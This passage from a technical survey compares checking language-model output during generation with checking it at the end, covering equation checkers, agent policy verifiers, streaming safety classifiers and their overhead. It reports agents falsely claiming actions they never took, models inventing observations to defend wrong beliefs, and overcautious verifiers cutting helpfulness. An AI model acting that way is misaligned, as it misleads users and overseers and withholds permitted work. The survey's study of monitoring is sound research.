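ToRA caught almost as many unsafe responses as the separate model and added far less time. Its advantage over the probe is less certain, because the probe raised fewer false alarms on the second set. The probe's threshold for flagging a response may in effect have been stricter, which would also make it catch fewer unsafe responses.

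ToRA adds only a short delay, but with a context of 4,000 tokens it needs about 41 percent more arithmetic than the language model alone. Most of this extra arithmetic uses capacity that would otherwise be idle, so the slowdown might be larger for a company serving many users at once, which would have less idle capacity. The short delay also depends on specially written GPU code. When Zibakhsh and colleagues ran the two copies together with standard software, the delay was 15 to 21 percent. The experiment used a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the same classifier would add proportionally less to a larger model.

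### Checking equations on an ordinary processor

Elimelech and colleagues run their equation checks on a CPU so that they don't compete for the GPU. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds. After each piece of output, a program searches for newly completed equations and splits chains such as a = b = c into pairs. It skips definitions, such as x = θ/A, and most equations that state a problem to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0. A computer algebra program then substitutes sample numbers into both sides of each remaining equation and compares the results.

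If the two sides differ, the system goes back and adds a note, worded as if the model had written it, that proposes redoing the step. The system makes at most three such corrections per problem.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each.

| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Tokens per answer without checks | Tokens per answer with checks |
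|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 3,320 | 3,520 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 2,579 | 2,748 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 1,753 | 1,877 |

The gains of 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points came with 6 to 7 percent more tokens. The model deleted only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average when it went back, so nearly all the extra tokens came from redoing its work after a correction.

For the two smaller models too, nearly all the improvement was in answers with a flagged equation, where accuracy rose by 6.0 to 6.4 points. For Qwen3-30B, about 82 percent of the net gain came from problems the model had solved in one to three of four unaided attempts. This makes sense because the program only flags errors, which is little help to a model that has no working method for the problem.

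The program's main limit is coverage, since it found a false equation in 22 to 72 percent of wrong answers, depending on the model. It can't detect a misread question or a correct calculation that starts from a wrong premise. It may also wrongly flag an equation that holds only under the conditions of the problem, because it checks each equation in isolation.

The experiment doesn't compare early correction with late correction, because the team never sent a flagged finished answer back to the model. About 54 percent of Qwen3-30B's answers were flagged, so one new attempt at each of those would add about 1,800 tokens per answer on average, nine times as many as the early corrections added. Cutting the finished answer off at the first false equation and letting the model continue from there would take fewer tokens. This would waste the text after the error but could produce the same corrections.

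### How interwhen follows a model's reasoning

Equations are easy for a program to find. The moves in a maze may be scattered through pages of reasoning, along with moves that the model considered and rejected. Bhat and colleagues use the model itself to collect them. On puzzles and programming problems, interwhen works as follows:

1. The model reasons normally. After every 40 paragraph breaks, the system makes a copy of the prefix, called a fork.
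2. The system adds a prompt to the copy that asks for the current state of the solution, such as the moves so far. The original continues in the meantime.
3. A program checks the state, for example by testing whether a move goes through a wall.
4. If the check passes or is undecided, the original continues without interruption.
5. If the check fails, the system discards what the original has written since the fork, adds feedback and resumes from that point.
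6. If the model exceeds the limit of five corrections, the system returns "No solution".

For customer-service agents, a program can read most of the state directly from the agent's commands, so the system doesn't need a fork of the main model. Commands that change data have to wait for the verifiers, but other commands can run during their checks.

A fork uses about 20 tokens to extract an arithmetic expression, 300 for a path through a maze and 800 for a set of spatial relationships. The program that checks the result needs very little computation by comparison. Runtime monitoring of ordinary software is similar. *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (2024) reports that analysing an event took about 5 microseconds in its experiments, and that most of the overhead came from collecting events and passing them to the monitor.

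In the tests, extraction got five of about 12,000 maze states wrong and missed 15. A missing state only leaves the verifier's result inconclusive, while a wrong one could cause a false alarm.

Bhat and colleagues write that forks add no delay when there are no violations. They don't report elapsed time because their experiments ran on shared servers, where other work affected the timings. The forks need GPU capacity, so the claim is plausible for a lightly used server but less so for a busy one.

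It cost about $2 to have a leading model write the verifiers for the telecom test below from a policy document. A person then compared all 20 rules with their formal versions and found no mismatches. Software can prove that the code matches the formal version of a rule, but a person still has to judge whether the formal version matches the policy.

### Step checks and answer checks at the same number of attempts

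Bhat and colleagues gave interwhen and generate-and-test the same verifiers and up to four attempts, and interwhen did better. Token use helps explain why. The table shows token use, including forks, as a percentage of the tokens in a single unchecked attempt. Game of 24 asks for an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24, and Verina is a code-writing benchmark.

| Task | Answer checks: accuracy | Tokens | Step checks: accuracy | Tokens |
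|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.8% | 100% | 97.9% | 133% |
| SpatialMap | 74.8% | 100% | 85.3% | 154% |
| Verina code | 64.0% | 216% | 76.5% | 226% |
| Game of 24 | 99.5% | 106% | 99.5% | 69% |

On Maze and SpatialMap, the answer checks seem to have caught almost no errors. Token use stayed at about 100 percent, so the model almost never retried, and allowing four attempts gave the same accuracy as allowing two. The verifiers worked well on intermediate steps but apparently couldn't detect wrong final answers. Those steps were still in the finished reasoning, where a post hoc verifier could have extracted and checked them. The comparison therefore shows the value of checking steps, which a developer could do during generation or afterwards.

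The answer checks did trigger retries on the code benchmark. With at most two attempts, interwhen reached 73.5 percent accuracy using 174 percent of the tokens, so it was more accurate and used fewer tokens than four attempts with answer checks. This result is more favourable to early checks, but the two methods may also have given the model different feedback. Bhat and colleagues describe the answer-check condition as repeated standard runs, so the model may not have seen the compiler's messages. Those messages made a large difference in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, even when the compiler ran only on complete programs.

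In Game of 24, monitoring can reduce the total computation. When a fork contains an expression that equals 24, interwhen prompts the model to stop and give that answer, so the model skips the rest of its reasoning. The team also stopped models without an external verifier, once they had stated the same answer several times. This reduced Qwen3-30B's token use on Maze by 32 percent with no loss of accuracy, but another model's by only 5 percent. The team chose the number of repetitions for each model and task after seeing the results, so a developer would probably save fewer tokens.

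### What raised the telecom score from 32 to 88 percent

The largest gain reported for interwhen comes from a test of 114 customer-service tasks at a telephone company. Qwen3-30B received the customer's details at the start and had to use the right commands while following the company's policy. The verifiers used up to three sources of information.

| Information used by the verifiers | Average score | Tokens |
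|---|---|---|
| No verifiers | 32.2% | 100% |
| Actions required by the customer's request | 38.7% | 112% |
| Written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Policy and rules found in practice runs | 71.1% | 97% |
| All three | 87.7% | 97% |

Checks based only on the written policy added 9.9 points, and adding rules found in practice runs raised the score by another 29.0. To find these rules, the team ran the model on ten separate training tasks and looked for requirements that the policy omitted or misstated. For example, the policy allowed an agent to add at most 2 gigabytes of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2. The verifiers could then give the model requirements that it could not have learned from the policy.

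The last 16.6 points came from checking that the agent had done everything the customer asked for before the conversation ended. This resembles a final check that sends unfinished work back to the agent.

Most of the increase therefore can't be credited to checking early. Bhat and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of timing because they didn't run the same verifiers, with the same feedback, only at the end. They also didn't test putting the extra rules in the model's instructions, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the information alone. Early checks have one clear advantage here, since a final check may come after the agent has already made a wrong change to an account.

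The gains were smaller for stronger models. On the same telecom tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 47.1 to 84.3 percent and GPT-5.4 Mini from 71.5 to 94.7. On a harder travel-booking benchmark, GPT-5.4 rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 percent, while Haiku rose from 17.0 to 23.0.

Much of this difference reflects how many failures there were to prevent. On the telecom tasks, the verifiers prevented 82 percent of Qwen's failures, 70 percent of Haiku's and 81 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's. On travel booking, they prevented only 6 to 7 percent of failures for all three models tested. The share prevented depended more on the task than on the strength of the model. But if each task needs about the same amount of checking, the time and computation spent per prevented failure still rise as the model improves.

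Strict verifiers can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. On an agent safety benchmark, the strictest version of interwhen raised the safety score from 48.8 to 72.3 percent, but the agent's helpfulness score on tasks it could complete safely fell from 98.2 to 89.3 percent. Bhat and colleagues attribute this drop to vague rules, which their verifiers interpreted cautiously.

### Safety classifiers that read streamed text

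Companies that run safety classifiers on all their traffic have a strong reason to reduce the computation each check takes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) explains that a classifier that writes a label after every token multiplies its computation by the length of the label. The paper's classifier instead calculates a probability directly from the internal state at each token. Because that state depends only on the text so far, a single pass through a response gives a verdict for every prefix.

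Checking takes less computation when a fast classifier screens everything and a slower one runs only where the first finds something suspicious. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports how much computation three designs added. The first generation added 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. A later classifier that read each response together with the user's request was harder to fool but added 50 percent. The final system, which screens all traffic with a probe and sends only flagged exchanges to a stronger set of classifiers, adds about 1 percent.

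If the first check uses almost no computation and the second adds 50 percent to the computation for an exchange, sending 2 percent of exchanges to the second check adds 1 percent overall. The first check can also raise more false alarms than a single classifier could, because the exchanges it flags go to the second check instead of being refused. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. Anthropic calculated the 1 percent overhead for a different model, Claude Opus 4.0, and the percentage would change with the amount of computation the main model uses.

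A classifier with a low average rate of false refusals can still wrongly refuse many questions on particular subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first generation, reports false alarms on 1.5 percent of chemistry questions from a general exam benchmark but 26 percent of chemistry questions from an advanced one. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms, so a company may have to choose between spending more on computation and wrongly refusing more specialists.

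A classifier designed for finished responses may not work if it runs more often. On Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the classifier WildGuard scored an F1 of 95.4 percent on complete responses. When it checked the text after every sentence, it flagged 45 percent of safe responses at least once. SentGuard, which the team trained on unfinished responses, falsely flagged an average of 7.4 percent across five benchmarks.

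Stopping harmful responses early saves some computation. SentGuard saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful response, depending on the benchmark. But if only one response in a thousand is harmful, even a saving of 451 tokens averages out to less than half a token across all responses. The main benefit of stopping early is that users see less harmful text.

OpenAI states in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors all external use of the model with tools for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost".

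### Keeping the overhead within a budget

The number of checks can vary widely between outputs. Elimelech and colleagues' program runs whenever the model completes a suitable equation, so a solution with many equations needs many checks. Engineers call this event-triggered monitoring. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) says this makes overhead unpredictable and proposes reading the system's state at regular intervals instead. Interwhen takes a similar approach for text, forking after every 40 paragraph breaks.

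Another option is to check only a sample of the output. According to *Tigris* (2021), a framework for monitoring software, sampling limits overhead, and some systems adjust the sampling rate to the current load. *PGuard* (2026) uses sampling in a safety classifier, which scores only some of the tokens. In the versions that keep a running memory of the text, every token still updates that memory, so the system can save part of the computation while basing each score on the whole prefix.

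A stricter method sets a limit on overhead in advance. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes a system that turns monitoring on and off so that overhead never exceeds the limit, but the monitor misses events while it is off. If a rule forbids two requests in a row without an answer, and the monitor records a request, a gap and another request, its record doesn't show whether an answer came during the gap.

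Skipped checks are easier to make up for in text than in a running program, where an event may leave no record. A sentence that the verifier skipped is still in the prefix, so a system that has used up its budget or fallen behind a fast model can check it later, as long as the system hasn't shown it to the reader or acted on it.

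## What a final check adds and what it can no longer see

A system can approve each of the twelve sentences in the company report and still deliver a report that omits the company's largest risk. Only a check of the whole report would catch the omission. But by then the source of a figure may be lost, and an agent may have acted on the figure. The best-known argument for final checks comes from the design of computer networks, where engineers faced a similar choice.

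### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B:

1. Computer A reads the file from its disk.
2. It divides the file into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to computer B.
4. Computer B puts the file back together.
5. It writes the file to its own disk.

The disk may return wrong data, a program may copy it incorrectly, memory may fail for a moment, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either computer may crash. The paper proposes one check at the end rather than separate protection for each step. Computer B reads the saved copy back from its disk and calculates a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does. Computer A compares this checksum with the original file's. If they differ, the program sends the file again.

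A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats, so the program would still need the final check. The network's own checks make retries less frequent, but they don't affect whether the copy the program finally accepts is correct. This is the end-to-end argument, which holds that only a check at the end, made with knowledge of what the application needs, can show that the whole task succeeded.

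A failure at MIT shows the risk of relying on checks along the way. A network there verified a checksum each time data passed between gateways (computers that connect networks), and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million. Over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files, whose owners had to check them by hand against old listings. Checks on text can leave similar gaps. For example, looking up facts after every sentence doesn't check the model's choice of which facts to include.

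Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for early checks. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 1,000 packets arrives complete about once in 23,000 attempts, so a program that checked only at the end would almost never finish. The receiver can instead check what has arrived so far and request the damaged portion again. These early checks save work, and they don't have to be perfect because the final check catches any errors they miss.

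### Which premises hold for generated text

The argument depends on conditions that a file transfer meets: failures are rare enough for a retry to work, the sender still has the file, and the copy can be checked almost infallibly against the original. The final check must also examine the outcome the user wants. The ARPANET, an early computer network, confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was little help to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Similarly, if an AI agent reports that it has issued a refund, the final check should examine the customer's account.

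Retries are less dependable for text because a model may repeat its mistake. Saltzer and colleagues took two or more failures on the same file as a sign that part of the system needed repair.

A generated text also has no original to compare it with. Majumdar separates tasks into those where the request determines what counts as correct, those where missing context could determine it, and those where it depends partly on taste. The company report involves all three. A verifier can recalculate a percentage from the report alone, but it needs the accounts to check the operating costs, and it has no fixed standard for judging whether the report reads well.

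A final verifier may apply even a clear standard badly. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had leading models look for faulty steps in finished solutions to competition mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62.5 percent of the faulty steps, and 81.7 percent of the steps it flagged were faulty. Pooling the findings of three copies of a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, produced scores up to 12 points higher than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved individually, at 8 to 16 percent of the cost of Opus. The score combined the share of faulty steps detected with the share of correct steps passed. More detailed verdicts also made retries more successful. Another model made a new attempt after each of 877 flagged solutions, and its accuracy was 76.2 percent when it was given a description of each defect and its severity, compared with 71.2 percent when it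 was given only the step numbers.

A final check against a wrong reference answer can be worse than a check with no reference. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested eight verifiers on 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to hard physics questions. While preparing the questions, the researchers found that 16 of 99 published reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. They also took solutions that ended in a wrong answer and told seven of the verifiers that this answer was correct. The verifiers flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Even Claude Fable 5, the most accurate verifier without a reference, went from flagging 83 percent of them to 19 percent.

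An unreliable final verifier changes what early checks are for. Let p be the share of drafts that contain an error, and d the share of those that the final verifier catches. If it raises no false alarms and the system retries until a draft passes, with independent attempts, the share of accepted texts that still contain an error is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

A perfect verifier (d = 1) catches every faulty draft, so no accepted text contains an error, whatever share p of drafts is faulty, as in the file transfer. But if 20 percent of drafts are faulty and the verifier catches 80 percent of them, 4.8 percent of accepted texts contain an error. Early checks that halve the share of faulty drafts reduce this to 2.2 percent, so they make accepted texts more reliable as well as saving work.

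That calculation assumes that the final verifier catches the same share of the remaining errors. If the early checks remove only errors that the verifier would have caught, halving the share of faulty drafts reduces the error rate among accepted texts only from 4.8 to 4.3 percent. Early checks improve the final text most when they use different evidence or a different type of verifier from the final check.

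### Errors that pass every separate check

A verifier has more information when it checks a finished text. The verifiers in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* also judged the physics solutions one step at a time, with later steps hidden and no reference answer. They missed 42 percent of the faulty solutions this way, compared with 38 percent when they saw each solution whole, and located the first error exactly in 20 percent of cases rather than 26 percent. The differences are small, and the instructions also differed. But the verifiers missed more faulty solutions step by step even though they had more chances to catch them, since a fail verdict on any step counted as detecting the error. This suggests that seeing the later text helped.

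Some errors lie in how sentences relate to each other. A verifier that checks each sentence separately will miss them even if it runs at the end, so a final check adds something only if it examines the text as a whole.

Checking each sentence of a text doesn't reveal what the text omits. If the company report never mentions that the company depends on a single supplier, every sentence in it can still match the accounts. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) includes an extreme case, a prompt that asks a model to build an answer from a set of true facts and to return an empty text if there are none. An empty text contains no false claims, but it doesn't answer the question. A verifier usually can't fail a text for an omission until the text is finished, and it then needs a list of what the text should contain. In the telecom test by Bhat and colleagues, the last check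 compared the agent's work with such a list and raised the score.

Two statements can contradict each other even if each has a source. Suppose a longer report states on page 2 that the company will keep its factory in Lyon, citing a March interview, and on page 30 that the factory will close, citing an October press release. Checking each statement against its source confirms both. To find the contradiction, a verifier has to compare the statements with each other. A text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 66 for the twelve-sentence report and 124,750 for a text of 500 sentences.

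An interleaved verifier that compares each new sentence with all the earlier ones makes as many comparisons as a final check, and it finds the contradiction as soon as the second statement appears. A final check is therefore no better at detecting this error unless the interleaved verifier reads only recent text. But rolling back to the outdated statement on page 2 would discard 28 pages, so a local edit would be better whether the contradiction is found during generation or at the end.

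Valid reasoning can also start from a misread question. In an example from *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a problem says that a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R and the later steps use that value consistently. A verifier that tests only whether each step follows from earlier ones would pass those later steps, whether it ran during generation or at the end. To catch the error, a check at one of those stages has to compare the solution with the question.

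This comparison can be made very early. *TuringSpace* (2026) studied how models solve interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. In 68 percent of the attempts it analysed, the model's wrong belief appeared within the first two steps, when the median attempt had used 18 percent of its reasoning tokens. The model then tended to use its later reasoning to defend the belief. In 36 attempts, the model worked out the correct solution and then rejected it, and in 86 percent of these it invented an observation. The models were interpreting screenshots, so their mistakes are similar to misreading a question but not the same. Still, the result supports checking a model's understanding of a task early in its reasoning.

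The parts of a program can each work alone but fail when combined. One function might return costs in thousands of euros while another expects euros, and each would pass its own test. The mismatch appears only when the two functions run together. Similarly, many of the translated programs in Zhou and colleagues' experiments compiled but failed their tests.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, measured a comparable loss in teams of AI agents. They divided information among the agents, which had to exchange it and reconstruct the full record. Even when every piece was correct, the reconstructed record scored about 34 percent lower than one from a system that had all the information from the start. Accuracy on the team's immediate question fell by only 7 to 12 percent, so a check of the answer would have missed most of the loss.

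### True claims that mislead in combination

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models to write biographies using Wikipedia passages that often described several people with the same name. One biography of Dick Hanley combined the birth year of a swimmer, 1936, with the death year of a man known for American football, 1970. Wikipedia supports both facts, so the biography scored 100 percent on FActScore, which checks each fact separately. But readers would think both dates belonged to one man. Citations don't prevent this, since each sentence can correctly cite a page about a different person.

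Chiang and Lee therefore changed the measure. Their version groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against that person's page alone. When human annotators applied both measures, Llama 2 13B scored 94.8 percent on the original and 78.4 percent on the new one, while an early version of ChatGPT scored 98.3 and 92.1 percent. Every name in the test belonged to several people, so the drop would be smaller for most biographies. They also note that a sentence can connect true facts falsely, for example by giving Mount Fuji's height as the reason for Tokyo's large population.

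The order of true statements can mislead too. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged the events in summaries of books and television episodes without inventing new ones. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, although the violence came first. FActScore, which checks facts separately, distinguished the true summaries from the misleading ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. The same model, GPT-4o mini, reached 0.64 when it judged each summary as a whole. This was the best result among the existing methods tested, but it still misses many misleading summaries. Current models may do much better. Both methods used the same model on finished texts, so the comparison shows the effect of judging the whole summary instead of separate facts.

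Splitting a text into separate claims is still the dominant way to check long texts, according to *TriQua* (2026), which tries to preserve context by attaching qualifiers to each basic fact. *SoK*, a survey, found no criterion that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split. It also warns that a logically sound claim can mislead if readers infer more from it than the evidence supports. Its assessment of arithmetic checks is more favorable. It describes VeriFin, which uses a logic program to check financial claims against official filings. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. So a company could use a program to check the figures in its report, but would still need a reader to judge the overall impression.

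### What the finished result no longer shows

A final verifier often receives only a finished text or the final state of a database. It can examine how the model produced the result only if the system kept a record.

A figure's source may no longer be available when the final check runs. Suppose the model correctly takes operating costs of €24 million from a web page but doesn't name the page in the report, and the company then replaces the page. A verifier that ran right after sentence 2 could have compared the figure with the page. One that runs at the end has to return "undecided" or find another source. The reviewer in Singh and Pawar's chain of agents was in a similar position because it had no access to the filings. Saving a copy of the evidence with each figure would let a final check make the same comparison as an early one.

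A correct answer can also leave wrong information behind for later tasks. In their main experiment, Wan and colleagues gave one agent in each team misleading evidence and added false facts to the information that all the agents shared. On one set of medical questions, teams of GPT-5 agents answered 86.2 percent correctly, often because the answer didn't depend on the false facts. But their reconstructed patient records scored 33.2 percent, and they identified the unreliable agent in 10.9 percent of cases. When models wrote broader treatment plans from records that still contained errors, 43 percent were inconsistent with plans based on the correct record. Because the researchers planted the errors, we can't tell from these figures how often such records arise naturally. But the results show that checking a final answer isn't enough to verify the information an agent stores for its next task.

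A model can also reach the right result after skipping a required step. The telecom policy requires agents to make certain checks before they change a customer's data plan. Bhat and colleagues point out that the benchmark's task score depends only on whether the agent makes the right change.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often apparently successful runs contained violations in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They used GPT-5 to check full transcripts for broken rules, false statements, neglected requests, and claims about actions that the agent had not carried out. GPT-5 flagged at least one violation in about 27 percent of its own successful runs and in 76 to 78 percent of those by Mistral Large 3. The researchers then examined all 131 flagged successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94 to 95 percent of them.

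Those rates also count violations other than skipped steps. In the airline tasks, 35 percent of GPT-5's violations were breaches of policy, and another 35 percent were false statements about the policy or the data. GPT-5 also sometimes promised an action, received the customer's confirmation and then never carried it out. The manual review covered only flagged successes, so it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. Models tend to be lenient towards their own mistakes, so 27 percent may be too low for GPT-5.

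Cao and colleagues found these violations after the runs had ended, so a final check can detect them if it has the full transcript. They also found faults in the benchmark's own final checks. Some checks penalised an agent for choosing a legitimate alternative. In other cases, the simulated customer ended the conversation while confirming an action, so the agent could not act and succeeded by accident.

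### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 154 of 237 physics solutions had the correct answer, but 24 of those 154 (16 percent) contained an error in the reasoning. Checking only the answer would catch none of the 24. Verifiers that read the reasoning flagged about 52 percent of them on average without a reference answer and about 44 percent with the correct answer, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the solution's own answer was wrong, giving verifiers the correct answer raised detection by 30 percentage points. A verifier given the correct answer can therefore seem much better at checking reasoning while mainly comparing answers.

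Most of the 24 errors did not affect the argument for the answer, but in two solutions the argument failed. One question asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player attaches a mute. The model instead explained why an amplitude goes down, and its answer was correct only because the frequency also goes down.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to Krasniqi and colleagues' theory of the same name, uses questions that models had to answer from supplied documents. Among solutions with at least one step that the documents did not support, 49.5 percent still reached the correct answer, compared with 22 percent (24 of 107) of the physics solutions that contained an error. The 49.5 percent figure may not be typical, because the benchmark deliberately uses solutions on which automatic judges had disagreed.

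If the user will publish the argument or apply the same method to another problem, the final check has to cover the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Actions already taken

A final check may also miss harm or come too late to prevent it. Althoubi tested edits that tell a system which function to replace by name. In 12.7 percent of cases, the system replaced a different function with the same name and reported no error. A later test would pass if it didn't run the damaged function.

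Late detection does less harm when the recipient can respond. Saltzer and colleagues contrast a live telephone conversation with a recorded message. A listener on a call can ask the speaker to repeat something, so the network should deliver sound without delay, even if it is slightly damaged. Accuracy matters more than speed for a recorded message, because the listener can't ask. A person chatting with a model can likewise question a doubtful figure, while someone who receives a published report may simply act on it.

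### Error types and the two timings

The table assumes that an early verifier has access to the prefix and the available sources, and that a final verifier has access to the finished result. Entries marked "experiment" are based at least partly on measurements, while those marked "principle" are based only on argument.

| Error | Check during generation | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Figure that contradicts its source | Can find it before later text uses it (experiment) | Can find it, but more text may need correction (experiment) |
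| Omission | Usually undecided, because later text could fill the gap (principle) | Can find it with a list of required content (experiment) |
| Contradiction between distant passages | Can find it at the second passage if the verifier rereads the first (principle) | Can find it if the verifier compares passages (principle) |
| Valid steps from a misread question | Can find it early by comparing the model's interpretation with the question (principle) | Can find it by the same comparison, with more work to redo (principle) |
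| Parts that fail together | Misses it until the parts can run together (principle) | Can find it by testing the whole (experiment) |
| True claims that mislead together | Misses it if the verifier takes each claim separately (principle) | Misses it claim by claim, but finds some cases by reading the whole text (experiment) |
| Figure whose source has been lost | Can check it while the source is available (principle) | Undecided unless the system kept the source (principle) |
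| Required step skipped | Can enforce the step before the agent acts (experiment) | Misses it in the result, but can find it in a full record (experiment) |
| Correct answer with faulty reasoning | Finds some faulty reasoning, though no test isolated correct answers (experiment) | Misses it in the answer, but finds some cases in the reasoning (experiment) |
| Harmful action | Can prevent it if the verifier recognises the problem first (experiment) | Too late to prevent it, and may be unable to undo it (principle) |
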